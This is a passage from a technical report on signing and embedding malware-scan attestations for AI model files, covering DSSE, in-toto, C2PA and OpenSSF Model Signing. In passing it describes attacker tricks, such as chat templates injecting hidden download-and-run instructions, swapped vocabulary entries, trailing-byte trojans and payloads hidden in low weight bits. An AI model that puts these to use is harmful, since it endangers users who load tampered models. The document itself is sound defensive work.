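  "payloadType": "application/vnd.in-toto+json",
  "payload": "ewogICJfdHlwZSI6…",
  "signatures": [
    {
      "keyid": "examplescan-2026",
      "sig": "MEUCIQ…"
    }
  ]
}
```

The payload is the statement in base64, an encoding that represents any bytes with 64 ordinary characters. In-toto statements are written in JSON, a text format in which two texts can mean the same thing but have different digests because their spacing differs. This is a common problem for signatures, because if a program changed the spacing of an unencoded statement after it was signed, the signature would no longer verify. Encoding the statement avoids this. With DSSE, the recipient's software decodes the payload, verifies the signature on exactly those bytes, and only then interprets them as JSON.

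The signature also covers the type label. Before signing, the software joins the label and the statement into one string and puts the length of each in front of it. For a 900-byte statement the string would begin like this:

`DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 900 {`

The number 28 is the length of the label. The lengths fix where the label ends and the statement begins, so an attacker can't shift characters from one to the other while keeping the signature valid. The signature also covers the label, so an attacker can't present a signed document of another type as an in-toto statement.

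The `keyid` is a hint about which public key to try. The signature doesn't cover it, so software must not treat it as proof of the signer's identity. An envelope can hold several signatures on the same statement. For example, a scanner company and a model hub could both sign one scan result if the hub had repeated the scan and got the same outcome.

### Which existing predicate could hold a model scan?

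The formats for vulnerability scans are the closest match. In August 2021 a developer, Dentrax (2021), opened a discussion on in-toto's repository called *Determine attestation format for vuln scans*. The opening draft used SARIF, a standard format for the output of code-analysis tools, as its predicate type. The discussion led to the Cosign specification, which has a field that can hold any scanner's full report. GUAC's developers based their version on Cosign's and planned to contribute it to in-toto. Xygeni, a software security company, says the resulting in-toto predicate, `vulns`, reports the vulnerabilities found and their severity scores, with details of the scanner, its databases and the time of the scan.

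Other predicates record outcomes more generally. in-toto's test-result predicate has an overall result and separate lists of tests that passed, gave a warning or failed. SLSA, a framework for securing how software is built, defines a verification summary in which a verifier records which policy it checked a file against, which attestations it relied on, and whether the file passed.

| Predicate | How it records the outcome | Difficulty for a model scan |
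|---|---|---|
| Cosign vulnerability scan | The scanner's own report, in any format | Software must understand every scanner's report format. |
| Xygeni's description of in-toto `vulns` | A list of vulnerabilities with severity scores | A new malicious payload has no entry in a vulnerability database. |
| in-toto test result | An overall result and three lists of tests | It has no list for tests that did not run. |
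| SLSA verification summary | PASSED or FAILED | It has no field for individual findings. |
| houba scan summary | A summary and a digest of the full report | The signer did not run the scan. |

A vulnerability is usually an accidental flaw in a known version of a program, and public databases give it an identifier. The Cosign example reports one such flaw, CVE-2021-28831, in two packages of a small Linux system and lists the version that fixes it. Malware in a model file generally has no identifier and no fixed version to install. An operator could still put a model scanner's report into Cosign's free-form field. The signature would work normally, but a user's software could not find the scan result unless it supported that scanner's format.

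An operator could also use the test-result predicate by treating each detection rule as a test. A clean file would then pass several hundred tests, and the list of passed tests would show which rules the operator claims to have applied. The predicate has a configuration field that could identify the scanner and its rules, though different operators would probably fill it in differently.

SLSA's summary is better suited to a later step, when a model enters a company's internal store. The company could check the model's scan results and publisher signature once, then sign a summary that its employees' computers accept. Those computers would not have to interpret each scanner's findings, but they would have to trust the company's check.

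Xygeni also describes SCAI, an in-toto predicate for recording attributes of software and evidence about its integrity. A scanner could use it to record an attribute such as "no malicious code found", but scanner companies would still have to agree on the wording before software could compare their results.

The best choice for model scanners is probably a new predicate that borrows the scanner, database and time fields from `vulns`, makes them required, and adds fields for scope and result. It would be of little use unless competing companies adopted the same predicate, and in-toto's review process is a reasonable place for them to agree on one.

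### A complete example

The example statement below expands the toy attestation from the start of the report, using an invented scanner and predicate. The digest is the real SHA-256 digest of the word "hello", and the other details describe an imaginary GGUF file. The values of `_type` and `predicateType` are short names here, but in a real statement they are web addresses.

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
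  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "toy-model.gguf",
      "digest": {
        "sha256": "2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824"
      }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "Example model scan v1",
  "predicate": {
    "scanner": {
      "name": "ExampleScan",
      "version": "4.2.0",
      "rulesVersion": "2026-02-27"
    },
    "startedOn": "2026-03-01T09:00:00Z",
    "finishedOn": "2026-03-01T09:02:10Z",
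    "scope": {
      "completed": [
        "metadata",
        "chat template",
        "tensor layout",
        "bytes after the last tensor"
      ],
      "failed": [],
      "excluded": [
        "learned backdoors",
        "other files in the repository"
      ]
    },
    "result": "no_threats_found",
    "findings": []
  }
}
```

The operator encodes this text, signs it and puts it in an envelope like the one above. Someone who verifies the signature learns that ExampleScan's operator claims it completed four checks on this file on 1 March and found no threats. The `excluded` list shows that the operator makes no claim about learned backdoors, which a reader might otherwise assume "no threats found" covers.

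Three weeks later, the scanner's developers add a rule for a newly discovered trick with chat templates. The operator scans the same file again, and this time the scanner reports a threat. The subject, scope and scanner version stay the same. These parts of the predicate change:

```json
{
  "scanner": {
    "name": "ExampleScan",
    "version": "4.2.0",
    "rulesVersion": "2026-03-20"
  },
  "startedOn": "2026-03-21T09:00:00Z",
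  "finishedOn": "2026-03-21T09:02:12Z",
  "result": "threats_found",
  "findings": [
    {
      "rule": "GGUF-TEMPLATE-007",
      "severity": "critical",
      "location": "tokenizer.chat_template",
      "description": "Adds a hidden instruction to download and run a script"
    }
  ]
}
```

The operator has to sign the new statement separately, because the old signature covers only the old text. Both statements now have valid signatures and matching digests, but they contradict each other. A user who has both can see from the times and rule versions why they differ, and that the March 21 result is based on better information. A user who has only the older statement will see a clean result, so an attacker has a reason to share only that one.

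### Why "no threats found", "not scanned" and "scan failed" need separate values

An empty list of findings can mean that the scanner checked the whole file and found nothing, never started, or crashed before it could report anything. Cosign's format has no separate status field to distinguish these cases. Its template shows the result as an empty pair of braces, and an operator could sign a record in that state. Similarly, the Palo Alto Networks scan page lists several rules under deserialization and runtime threats but nothing under "Backdoor Threats", so a reader can't tell whether the scanner looked for backdoors.

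Software testers dealt with this problem long ago. e3-testsuite, a testing tool, distinguishes a test that failed from one that could not finish, which it calls an error. It also has separate values for a test that never started and for one that started but detected that it could not work on that computer. HexDocs' *Test*, a set of standard labels for test records, likewise separates the result of a single test (pass or fail) from the status of the whole run, which can be skipped, aborted or timed out.

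When a malware scanner reports an error, its operator can't assume the scanner is at fault, because an attacker may have built the file to cause the error. In software testing, by contrast, an error more likely comes from the test or the testing framework than from the software under test, according to e3-testsuite's documentation. Python follows the instructions in a pickle file in order, so a payload near the beginning can run before Python reaches a broken instruction later in the file. A scanner that stops at the broken instruction and discards what it has already found would miss the payload. The two malicious models that ReversingLabs found on Hugging Face got past PickleScan with broken pickle data.

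In Qin and colleagues' measurements, about 4% of the files that ModelScan failed to process were malicious, compared with about 1% of those it reported clean, though the ratio would differ in another sample. Recording the failures as "no threats found" would have mixed this riskier group with the safer one, and recording them as "threats found" would have wrongly flagged about 209 harmless files. A separate value for failed scans lets a user send the unprocessed files to another scanner.

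"Not scanned" calls for a different response from "scan failed". A scanner may skip a file because it doesn't support the format, the file is too large or the operator excluded it. The user can often solve this by choosing a scanner that supports the file. After a failed scan, the user also has to consider that somebody may have damaged the file on purpose. For the ARTEX agent's second model, which had no weights to scan, users would have learned more from a signed "not scanned" result than from the absence of a warning.

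Some tools already make part of the distinction. When HiddenLayer's scanner checks models in Unity Catalog, a system for managing a company's data and models, it adds one tag for the scan's status and another for the threat level. HiddenLayer's *Learn from our AI Security Experts* lists the statuses as pending, done and failed, and the threat levels as ranging from safe to critical. cicd-sensor, which monitors software build jobs, gives the final result in its in-toto records as "passed", "detected" or "terminated".

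Software that reads more than one format can misinterpret results because the same word has different meanings. HiddenLayer's "failed" means that the scan itself failed, whereas SLSA's "FAILED" means that the verifier completed its check and rejected the file. A program that translated one directly into the other would report a crashed scan as a rejection, or the reverse.

Real scans also produce mixed outcomes. A scanner might find a trojan in the first half of a file and crash in the second half. The example predicate could handle this with a fixed order of precedence:

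- If the scanner found any threat, the result is `threats_found`, even if some checks failed.
- If it found none but at least one check failed, the result is `scan_failed`.
- If it attempted no checks, the result is `not_scanned`.
- Only if it completed every check it attempted, and found nothing, is the result `no_threats_found`.

The order stops a crash from hiding a threat that the scanner has already found, but an operator can still attempt one easy check, exclude the rest and sign `no_threats_found`. A user's software therefore has to read the scope as well as the result.

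## Where in a model file can the signature go?

A scanner's operator can store a signed scan result inside the model file or outside it. A result stored inside stays with the model when someone copies the file, but adding it changes the file that the operator has just scanned and signed.

### The self-reference problem

The toy model file from earlier contains only the word "hello", and its SHA-256 digest begins 2cf24dba. Suppose the operator signs a statement containing that digest and adds the signature to the end of the file. If the six characters " world" stand in for the signature, the file becomes "hello world" and its digest begins b94d27b9. A user who computes the digest of the whole file will find that it doesn't match the signed one, although nobody has tampered with the file.

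Signing the new digest doesn't help, because writing the new signature into the file changes the digest again. The operator would need a signature that, once written into the file, gives the file the same digest that was signed. Each attempt would have about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of success.

A signer can avoid the problem by leaving the part of the file that holds the signature out of the digest, by computing the digest from the model's contents instead of the raw file, or by keeping the signature outside the file.

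### Leaving a slot out of the digest

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that develops signed records of where photos, videos and other files came from. It calls such a record a manifest. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the group's technical specification, lets a signer exclude chosen byte ranges from the digest. For a model file, the procedure could go like this:

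1. The signing program inserts an empty slot, say 4,000 bytes long, into the file's metadata.
2. It computes the digest of all the bytes before and after the slot.
3. It puts this digest, with the slot's position and length, into the statement and signs it.
4. It writes the signed statement into the slot and fills the leftover space with zeros.

The user's software skips the same 4,000 bytes when it recomputes the digest. The program has to fix the slot's size at the start, because a longer slot would move every byte after it and change the length recorded in the file's header.

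The signature covers the slot's position and length, so an attacker can't widen the slot later. A careless signer can still make it too wide. If the slot included the whole metadata block, anyone could rewrite the chat template without changing the digest. Unused space in the slot is also unprotected, so the user's software should reject a slot that contains anything except one signed statement and zeros.

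Another approach is to remove the signature before computing the digest. WritersLogic's *c2pa-ml 0.2.0*, a programming library that embeds C2PA manifests in model files, has a function that removes the manifest and restores the file's original bytes. The user's software could restore the file in memory and compare its digest with the one the scanner recorded. The same digest would then identify the model with or without its embedded signature. This works only if the restored file matches the original exactly, because one extra space in the header would change the digest.

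### Hashing the contents in a fixed order

A signing program can also compute the digest from the file's parsed contents. It sorts the tensors by name and feeds each one's name, number format, shape and values to the hash function. It does the same with the metadata entries, leaving out only the entry that holds the signature. Two files that store the same contents in a different order will have the same digest.

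A digest of the tensors and metadata entries works only if every verifier follows the same rules and those rules cover everything the loader reads. Suppose an attacker gives a file two entries named `chat_template`. If the verifier hashes the first and the loader uses the second, the signature is valid but the user gets the attacker's template. The verifier therefore has to reject duplicate names. It also has to check separately for bytes that belong to no tensor or metadata entry, because the digest doesn't include them. Mir2k's trojan sat after the last tensor, so it would have left the digest unchanged.

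Hashing only the tensors is unsafe, even though they make up nearly all of the file and change least often. In a GGUF file, the chat template is part of the metadata, so Mir2k could have rewritten it to produce PowerShell commands while keeping a valid tensor signature. The metadata also holds the vocabulary, which matches each token number to a piece of text. An attacker who swapped the entries for "yes" and "no" would make the software print "no" whenever the model produced the token for "yes", without changing any weights.

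The H5 format has the same weakness. *Decoding HDF5*, a forensic study of model files saved by TensorFlow, found the weights in one group, `model_weights`, and the model's configuration in a separate attribute, `model_config`. In Keras models, that configuration describes the layers, including any Lambda layers with code in them. If the signature covered only a digest of the weights group, an attacker could add executable code to the model without invalidating the signature.

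### Metadata fields

Most model formats have a place for descriptive metadata. A signature can be stored there as an ordinary entry, but anyone who can edit the file can delete that entry.

**Safetensors.** The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of its header. The header is JSON text and can include an entry named `__metadata__` for information other than the tensor descriptions. A signed file's header might look like this:

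```json
{
  "__metadata__": {
    "format": "pt",
    "scan-attestation": "eyJwYXlsb2FkVHlwZSI6…"
  },
  "layer1.weight": {
    "dtype": "F16",
    "shape": [1000, 1000],
    "data_offsets": [0, 2000000]
  }
}
```

The metadata can contain only text, so the program has to encode the signature in base64, which makes it about a third longer. Adding the entry lengthens the header and moves the weights further into the file. The tensor positions remain correct because they are offsets from the end of the header.

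Loaders ignore metadata entries they don't recognize. A signature stored in one survives ordinary copying of the file. But a program that loads the tensors and saves them again writes a new header, and the signature is lost unless the developer wrote the program to carry it over.

Because the header is at the start of the file, a user's software could read an embedded scan result before downloading 50 gigabytes of weights. Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows how a short program can read a model's header from the hub with two small requests, one for its length and one for the text. The software could then verify the operator's signature on the statement and reject a model with a signed "threats found". It could not yet accept a "no threats found", because checking that the statement belongs to the file requires the whole file.

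**GGUF.** A GGUF file stores its metadata as named fields, each with a declared type. A field can hold an array of bytes, so the signature can be stored without base64 encoding. ggml's specification lets people add new information without breaking compatibility, and a loader can skip a field it doesn't use.

GGUF requires the weights to start at a multiple of a set number of bytes, usually 32. If the metadata ends at byte 1,000,000, adding a 2,500-byte signature field moves the end to 1,002,500. That is not a multiple of 32, so the program adds 28 bytes of padding and the weights begin at 1,002,528. As in safetensors, the tensor positions are relative to the start of the weights and don't need to change. Copying the file preserves the field, but conversion may not, depending again on the converter.

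**ONNX.** The ONNX format stores a model's computational graph with its weights, so that different programs can run the same model. Its list of text properties, `metadata_props`, can hold a signature encoded in base64. The model runs without this property, and a tool that exports the model to another format may drop it. A single ONNX file can't exceed two gigabytes, so larger models keep their weights in separate files. A signature in the main file protects those weights only if the signed statement includes the separate files' digests.

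**H5 and PyTorch files.** *Decoding HDF5* identifies attributes, groups and datasets as the objects that someone can add to a saved H5 model. A signature would fit in an attribute, which is a named value attached to another part of the file. The study also found that file size rises linearly with the number of trained parameters, so an unexpectedly large file may contain injected data. This check would probably miss a signature, because even a 2,420-byte signature would add only 0.15% to a 1,600-kilobyte file, which is among the largest the researchers plotted for small image networks.

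Current PyTorch files are ZIP archives with a pickle file inside, and a signature can be stored as a separate file in the archive. Putting it inside the pickle would be a mistake, because the user's software would have to process possibly malicious instructions to reach the signature meant to show whether they are safe.

### After the last tensor

GGUF loaders ignore bytes after the last tensor, so an operator could append the signed statement there. This is the simplest way to embed a signature because it doesn't change the header or move the weights. If the original file was 5,000,000,000 bytes long, the first 5,000,000,000 bytes of the signed file are identical to it, so their digest matches the one the scanner recorded.

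The verifier should use the file's header to work out where the tensors end. If it relied on a length stored in the appended data, an attacker could shorten that length and leave part of the model out of the digest.

Appended signatures have a serious practical problem because attackers also add data to the end of model files. A scanner that flags surplus bytes would flag every model signed this way, but ignoring those bytes would miss trojans like Mir2k's. A workable rule would allow one signed statement in a recognized format, up to perhaps 64 kilobytes, and treat anything else there as a finding. A payload of several megabytes would exceed that limit, but a short script would not.

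Anyone can remove an appended signature by cutting the file to its original length. Copying the file keeps the signature, but converting it usually loses it, since a converter reads only the parts of the file it is written to handle. Appending also can't work for safetensors, whose loader rejects extra bytes.

### In the weights themselves

A model has so many weights that a signature can fit in their least significant bits. The program replaces the lowest bit of each chosen weight with one bit of the signature. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, produces 64-byte signatures:

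64 bytes × 8 bits = 512 bits, so 512 weights

ML-DSA-44 belongs to a newer family of schemes, designed to resist quantum computers, and its signatures are much longer:

2,420 bytes × 8 bits = 19,360 bits, so 19,360 weights

In a model with a billion weights, 19,360 weights are about 0.002% of the total. The user also needs the statement that the signature covers. A 900-byte statement in a signing envelope with an Ed25519 signature takes up roughly 1,400 bytes, or 11,200 weights. With ML-DSA-44, the envelope would need about 36,000 weights.

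Changing the lowest fraction bit of a weight has little effect on its value. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with seven fraction bits, where the change is at most 1/128, or 0.8%. In a 32-bit format it is at most about 0.00001%. About half of the chosen bits will already have the right value by chance, so a 512-bit Ed25519 signature changes only about 256 weights. The model's behaviour will almost always be the same, but the model does use these bits in its calculations, whereas loading software would ignore an unknown metadata entry.

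The self-reference problem applies here too. To avoid it, the program can set the chosen bits to zero before computing the digest, then sign the digest and write the signature into those bits. A verifier reads the signature, sets the bits back to zero, recomputes the digest and checks the signature against it. Everyone has to know which weights to read, so an attacker can also find the signature and erase it by setting the same bits to zero. Keeping the positions secret would make removal harder, but then ordinary users couldn't verify the signature.

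The main advantage of hiding the signature in the weights is that it can survive a change of format that discards metadata. If a program copies the weights from a PyTorch file to a safetensors file at the same precision, the signature will still be there, though quantization would destroy it. A verifier can confirm the copied signature only if the signer hashed the contents by rules that give the same digest for both formats.

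#### Ownership watermarks and fragile marks

A signature in the weights differs from an ownership watermark, which a company uses to show that someone has copied its model. Designers of watermarks spread a small amount of information across many weights, or train the model to give unusual answers to secret questions, so that the mark can survive further training and attempts to remove it. That robustness would be harmful in a scan result. If an attacker trained a backdoor into the model and a "no threats found" mark survived, users would see a clean result for weights the scanner had never examined.

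Like a hidden signature, a fragile watermark is meant to break when anyone edits the model, but it may not identify a signer. Some fragile watermarks can't be read without a secret. A broken watermark shows only that the expected mark is missing, so a user who doesn't already know that the publisher marked the model can't tell an edited model from an unmarked one.

Both methods overwrite part of the original model unless the mark is reversible. Guan, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication*, used a technique called histogram shifting. A short list of whole numbers shows how it works:

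| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Original | 0, 3, 0, 1, 0 |
| Add 1 to every value above 0, so that no value is 1 | 0, 4, 0, 2, 0 |
| Write the bits 1, 0, 1 into the zeros | 1, 4, 0, 2, 1 |

To read the mark, a program goes through the list and records each 0 or 1 as a bit. It then restores the original list exactly by changing the 1s back to 0s and subtracting 1 from the larger values. In experiments, Guan and colleagues found that the mark changed the networks' classification accuracy by less than 0.5% and that they could recover all the original parameters.

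With a reversible mark, the user's software could extract the signature, restore the original weights, and check the signature against the same weights the scanner examined. A publisher's earlier signature on those weights would also still be valid after the restoration. The experiments used classification networks, so they don't show how much a similar mark would affect a large language model. Reversibility also doesn't stop an attacker from removing the mark, and it gives them a way to do so that restores the original weights.

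#### Conflict with defences against hidden payloads

Attackers can hide malware in the same low bits. *Zero-Trust Artificial Intelligence Model Security Based on Moving Target Defense* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) describes two defences from earlier work: randomly changing bits and quantizing the weights. Both are forms of content disarm and reconstruction, in which a program rebuilds every incoming file in a safer form, whether or not it looks malicious.

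These defences would also destroy a hidden signature. If a program flips each low bit with only 1% probability, the chance that all 512 bits of an Ed25519 signature survive is 0.99⁵¹², or about 0.6%. For the 19,360 bits of an ML-DSA-44 signature, the chance is effectively zero. The program can't distinguish a signature from encrypted malware by appearance, because both look like random bits. It could check for a valid signature at an agreed position, but it would then have to leave the other weights unchanged too.

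An error-correcting code, which adds spare bits so that software can repair damaged ones, might save a signature stored in the weights from a few random flips. Verification would still fail, because the signed digest covers all the weights and the rest of them would no longer match it. A signer could leave every weight's low bit out of the digest, but attackers could then hide data in those bits again, which the defence was meant to prevent.

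Cleaning a model file can also invalidate a signature stored in its metadata or in a separate file. Gilkarov and Dubin built a tool that loads a pickle under restrictions and exports a new pickle or safetensors file. They reported that it disarmed 100% of the malicious files in their tests. The exported file has different bytes, so an earlier scan result no longer matches it. An organisation that cleans its models should therefore verify the original signature first, clean the file, and then scan and sign the new version.

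### Companion files and registry entries

A signature outside the model file avoids the self-reference problem because adding it doesn't change the file. The simplest option is a companion file, or sidecar, with a name such as `toy-model.gguf.sig`. OMS, the open format for signing all of a model's files together, uses a detached file like this.

If the signature is in a companion file, it can't stop the model from loading, because loaders never open that file. One companion file can also cover a model split into dozens of parts by listing a digest for each. But a user who downloads only the weights, or sends a colleague one file from the folder, accidentally leaves the signature behind. Anyone who controls the folder can also delete the companion file. If the model is converted, the companion file may still be in the folder, but its digests won't match the new model.

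A registry entry keeps the signed statement on a server under the model's digest, much as Cosign does for container images. C2PA supports a similar service, called a manifest repository, and recommends it for formats that can't hold an embedded manifest or when separate storage is more convenient.

A user can still find a registry entry after the model file is renamed or copied, by computing the digest of any copy and looking it up. But the server's operator, or someone with permission to change its entries, can delete the result. The user also needs a connection to the right server, so a bank that runs models on a network without internet access would have to copy the entries along with the models.

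C2PA also describes a way to recover a lost manifest when the file's bytes have changed. Software can search a repository for the original record using a soft binding, which is a fingerprint or invisible watermark that identifies the content approximately. The specification forbids using a soft binding as a hard binding, which is a cryptographic digest that matches only the exact content. A watermark in a model could therefore help a user find the scan result of the model's ancestor, but it couldn't show that the result applies to the user's file.

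### C2PA's guidance for AI models

C2PA has the most developed standard that covers both embedded and companion records for models. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* applies its media format to datasets, training software and models. The guidance presents manifests as protection against tampering. A user could verify a model's signature, see what type of model it is and follow its history.

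A C2PA manifest has three main parts. Assertions are statements, such as the file's digest or its type. The claim lists the assertions with a digest of each, and the claim signature covers the claim. Changing one word in an assertion changes its digest, which then no longer matches the one in the signed claim.

The guidance gives the example of a model in the format of OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, which stores the network's structure in one file and its parameters in another. A publisher can list the two files as separate "ingredients", each with a web address and a digest. Alternatively, a single manifest can give the folder's address and a list of the files with their digests. The guidance suggests the same two options for large language models split across many files.

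The digests in the example are evidently placeholders, so developers should not copy it as it stands. The structure file, the parameter file and the training data all have the same digest, which is impossible for three different files. In the folder version, the two entries name different hash functions but have the same digest. The same values appear in versions 2.2 and 2.3 of C2PA's guidance.

#### Adding a scan result

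The guidance doesn't describe an assertion for malware scans, but C2PA lets organisations define their own assertions, with labels that begin with their domain name. The invented ExampleScan could put the fields of its scan result in an assertion labelled `com.examplescan.model-scan`.

The claim has two lists of assertions. The specification attributes "created" assertions to the signer, while "gathered" assertions come from elsewhere and the signer doesn't vouch for them. If a publisher copies ExampleScan's result into its own manifest as a gathered assertion, the publisher's signature shows that the result was part of the manifest but not that ExampleScan produced it. To show that, ExampleScan's operator should sign its own manifest and list the result as created.

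A model file can carry both the publisher's manifest and the scanner's, because C2PA keeps manifests together in a manifest store. The publisher could add its manifest first, and the scanner could then add one that refers to it. If the two signers instead wrote to separate slots and each digest excluded only that signer's own slot, adding the scanner's signature would invalidate the publisher's.

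C2PA also lets someone who builds a new file from an old one redact, or remove, assertions from the old manifest. They must list the removed assertions in the new claim, and they may not remove the digest that ties the manifest to its file. A volunteer who converted a model could therefore redact a "threats found" result, but a careful user would see from the listed label that a scan result was missing. An attacker who ignores the rules can delete the entire manifest store and leave no such trace.

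Embedding a newer scan result means distributing the model file again. An external reference assertion can avoid this by pointing to a web page whose contents change, such as ExampleScan's latest result for the model. C2PA doesn't hash that page, and software following the standard is to treat its contents as advisory unless something else verifies them. The page would therefore have to contain its own signed statement.

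#### Versions after 2.2

C2PA's guidance for models barely changed between version 2.2 of its specification (May 2025) and version 2.3 (December 2025). The guidance says that the text and binary files used for datasets can't hold an embedded manifest, and it recommends a sidecar, which is a separate file that holds the manifest. Its model examples likewise refer to the model files by web address.

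The specification has since reached at least version 2.4, which Google's published code for reading validation results links to. WritersLogic's *c2pa-ml 0.1.0* stated that C2PA had no dedicated method for embedding manifests in model files, but version 0.2.0 reports binding rules for ONNX and safetensors. C2PA's release notes for 2.3 mention new support for plain text and audio files but not for models, so C2PA probably added the model rules in 2.4 or later.

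The older library stored manifests under the name `c2pa.manifest`, but the standard now uses `c2pa:manifest`. Software that looks only for the standard name would therefore miss the manifest in a file signed with the older library.

GGUF still has no official method for embedding a signature. *c2pa-ml 0.2.0* can write a manifest into a GGUF file and read it back, but the specification doesn't define which bytes the digest should skip, so the library returns an error rather than applying its own rule. This matters because volunteers distribute many converted models as GGUF files. For now, a companion manifest with a digest of the complete file is the safer choice for these files. *atlas-c2pa-lib* (2025) is another option for developers who want to create and verify manifests for machine-learning files.

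### Embedded and detached signatures compared

Detached signatures usually suit scan results better. Scanners gain new rules every few weeks, and an operator can publish a new detached result without changing a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. An embedded copy is useful for models that people pass around by hand or use offline. An operator can provide both, as long as software can recover the original file's digest from the embedded version.

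| | Embedded signature | Detached signature |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the model file | Changes its bytes and its full digest | None |
| Copying only the model file | Keeps the signature | Leaves a companion file behind; a registry entry remains available by digest |
| Who can remove it | Anyone who can edit the file | Anyone who controls the folder or registry |
| Converting the model | Usually loses the signature | Leaves the signature in place, but it doesn't match the new file |
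| Adding a newer scan result | Requires a new copy of the model file | Requires only a new companion file or registry entry |
| Several signers | They must share a slot or agree on what to exclude | Each can add a separate signature |
| Support for file formats | Needs rules for every format | Works with any format |
| Models with many files | Must also cover the files outside the signed one | One signed list can cover them all |
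| Offline use | Works | Works with a companion file, but not with an online registry |
| Finding the signature | Software must parse part of an untrusted model file | Software can read a small separate file first |

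## How are released models signed today?

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is an open format for signing all of a model's files together. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group for open-source software security, published it in June 2025, and NVIDIA and IBM use it for models they release. An OMS signature shows which files a publisher released. It doesn't include scan results, but a scanner's operator can refer to the same files by their digests.

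### Signing a folder of files

A language model is usually released as a folder with several weights files, settings, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and sometimes scripts. A publisher could sign each file separately, but Red Hat points out that people could then combine signed files that don't belong together. For example, if a publisher corrects a faulty chat template in version 2 of a model, an attacker could put the old template with the new weights, and every file would still have a valid signature from the publisher.

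OMS prevents this by signing a single list of files, called a manifest. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that works for models of any type and size. The signing program follows four steps:

1. It computes a digest of every file in the folder.
2. It writes each file's path and digest into the manifest.
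3. It puts the manifest in an in-toto statement and signs it in a DSSE envelope, the same two layers that a scan attestation can use.
4. It saves the envelope in a separate file, called a bundle, with the key or certificate that a verifier needs. The usual filename is `model.sig`.

Hashing large weights files is slow, so the program can split a file into parts, called shards, and hash several at once. The bundle records which method the program used. According to CoSAI, listing digests individually also helps when a repository offers the same model in several formats, because a user who needs only the safetensors version could check only those files.

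The signer can also leave files out of the signature. Most OMS users would start with *model_signing*, a library hosted by Sigstore, an OpenSSF project that provides free signing tools and services. One example in the library's documentation excludes the README and all files belonging to Git, the version-control system that many model repositories use. Anyone could then rewrite the README without invalidating the signature. This cannot change the model, but an attacker could add instructions to run a harmful command.

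To verify a model, the user's software checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the digests from the files on disk, and compares them with those in the manifest. hsiangjenli's *Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool* lists one more step, checking a single digest for the whole model. CoSAI suggests using such a digest to refer to the model in other supply-chain documents.

To match scan results to OMS signatures, developers need to know which digest the signed statement names as its subject. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes a statement with every file as a subject, but the library's reference documentation and hsiangjenli's tutorial put the list of files in the predicate. Software that searches only the subjects for a file's digest could miss it.

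### A three-file example

Suppose a toy model has three files, each containing one word or number. The publisher signs the manifest, and an attacker later changes the setting in `config.json` from 1 to 2.

| File | Contents | Digest in the manifest | Digest on the user's disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 1, changed to 2 | 6b86b273… | d4735e3a… |
| `tokenizer.txt` | world | 486ea462… | 486ea462… |
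| `weights.bin` | hello | 2cf24dba… | 2cf24dba… |

The signature on the manifest is still valid because nobody has changed the manifest. The comparison fails on `config.json`, so the software rejects the whole model, including the two files that match.

If the attacker wrote the new digest into the manifest, the publisher's signature would no longer verify. The attacker could also sign the new manifest with their own key. That signature would be valid but from the wrong person, so the library requires users to state whose signature they expect.

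Adding a fourth file, such as a script, would also cause a mismatch. IBM tells users of its Granite models to make sure, before they run the check, that nobody has added, removed or modified any files. The attacker's easiest option is to delete `model.sig`. The model then looks like any other unsigned model, and only a user who expected a signature will notice that it is missing.

A successful signature check applies only to the files as they were at that moment, so CoSAI recommends verifying a model right after downloading it and again just before loading it. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) also want hubs to check signatures on upload, and developers to check them before using one model to build another.

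### Plain keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets the publisher choose how to manage keys. The manifest is the same in every case, but who the user has to trust depends on that choice.

With a plain key pair, the publisher gives its public key to users directly. The bundle may include a copy, but an attacker who replaces the bundle can replace that copy too, so users need to get the key from somewhere else, such as the publisher's website or a contract. They also rely on the publisher to keep the private key safe, possibly for years. The library can use a key stored in a hardware device, which makes the key harder to steal.

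With a certificate chain, users start from a root certificate they already trust. The root authority vouches for the publisher's certificate, sometimes through intermediate authorities, and the publisher's certificate identifies the signing key. A company can run its own authority, so its employees need only one root certificate for all its internal models.

NVIDIA uses certificates to verify model signatures. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it tells users to download the model and its signature from NGC, the company's model catalog, then download NVIDIA's certificate, also from an NGC address, and run the check. Someone who took control of NGC could replace all three, and a first-time user's check would still succeed. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change. NVIDIA also recommends checking the digest of the verification tool, since a fake tool could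 report success for any model.

Sigstore's own method avoids long-lived keys. The signer needs only a login:

1. The signer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated build job can use its own identity instead.
2. The signing software generates a temporary key pair and sends the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, with proof of the login.
3. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the key to the login identity. It expires soon afterwards but lasts long enough to sign one model.
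4. The software signs the manifest and discards the private key.
5. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the signature and certificate. The software stores the certificate and proof of the log entry in the bundle.

The signature can still be verified after the certificate expires because the log entry's timestamp shows that the signer used the certificate while it was valid.

To verify a Granite model, for example, a user enters the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the address of IBM's login service. The user must know both in advance. A signature from a similar address at another company would be just as valid cryptographically.

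| | What the user needs first | Whom the user trusts | If an attacker gains access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain key pair | The publisher's public key | The publisher, to protect the private key | A thief can sign models until users stop accepting the key |
| Certificate chain | A trusted root certificate | The certificate authorities and the publisher | An authority can revoke the certificate, which helps if users' software checks for revocation |
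| Sigstore | The publisher's login identity and login provider | The login provider, Fulcio, Rekor and whoever controls the account | A thief can sign models until the publisher recovers the account, but the log records each signature |

CoSAI argues for short-lived certificates because attackers can steal long-lived keys, and it cites the SolarWinds attack as an example. It is a poor one because SolarWinds itself signed the backdoored libraries, and a certificate that expired within minutes would not have prevented that.

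### How a transparency log helps

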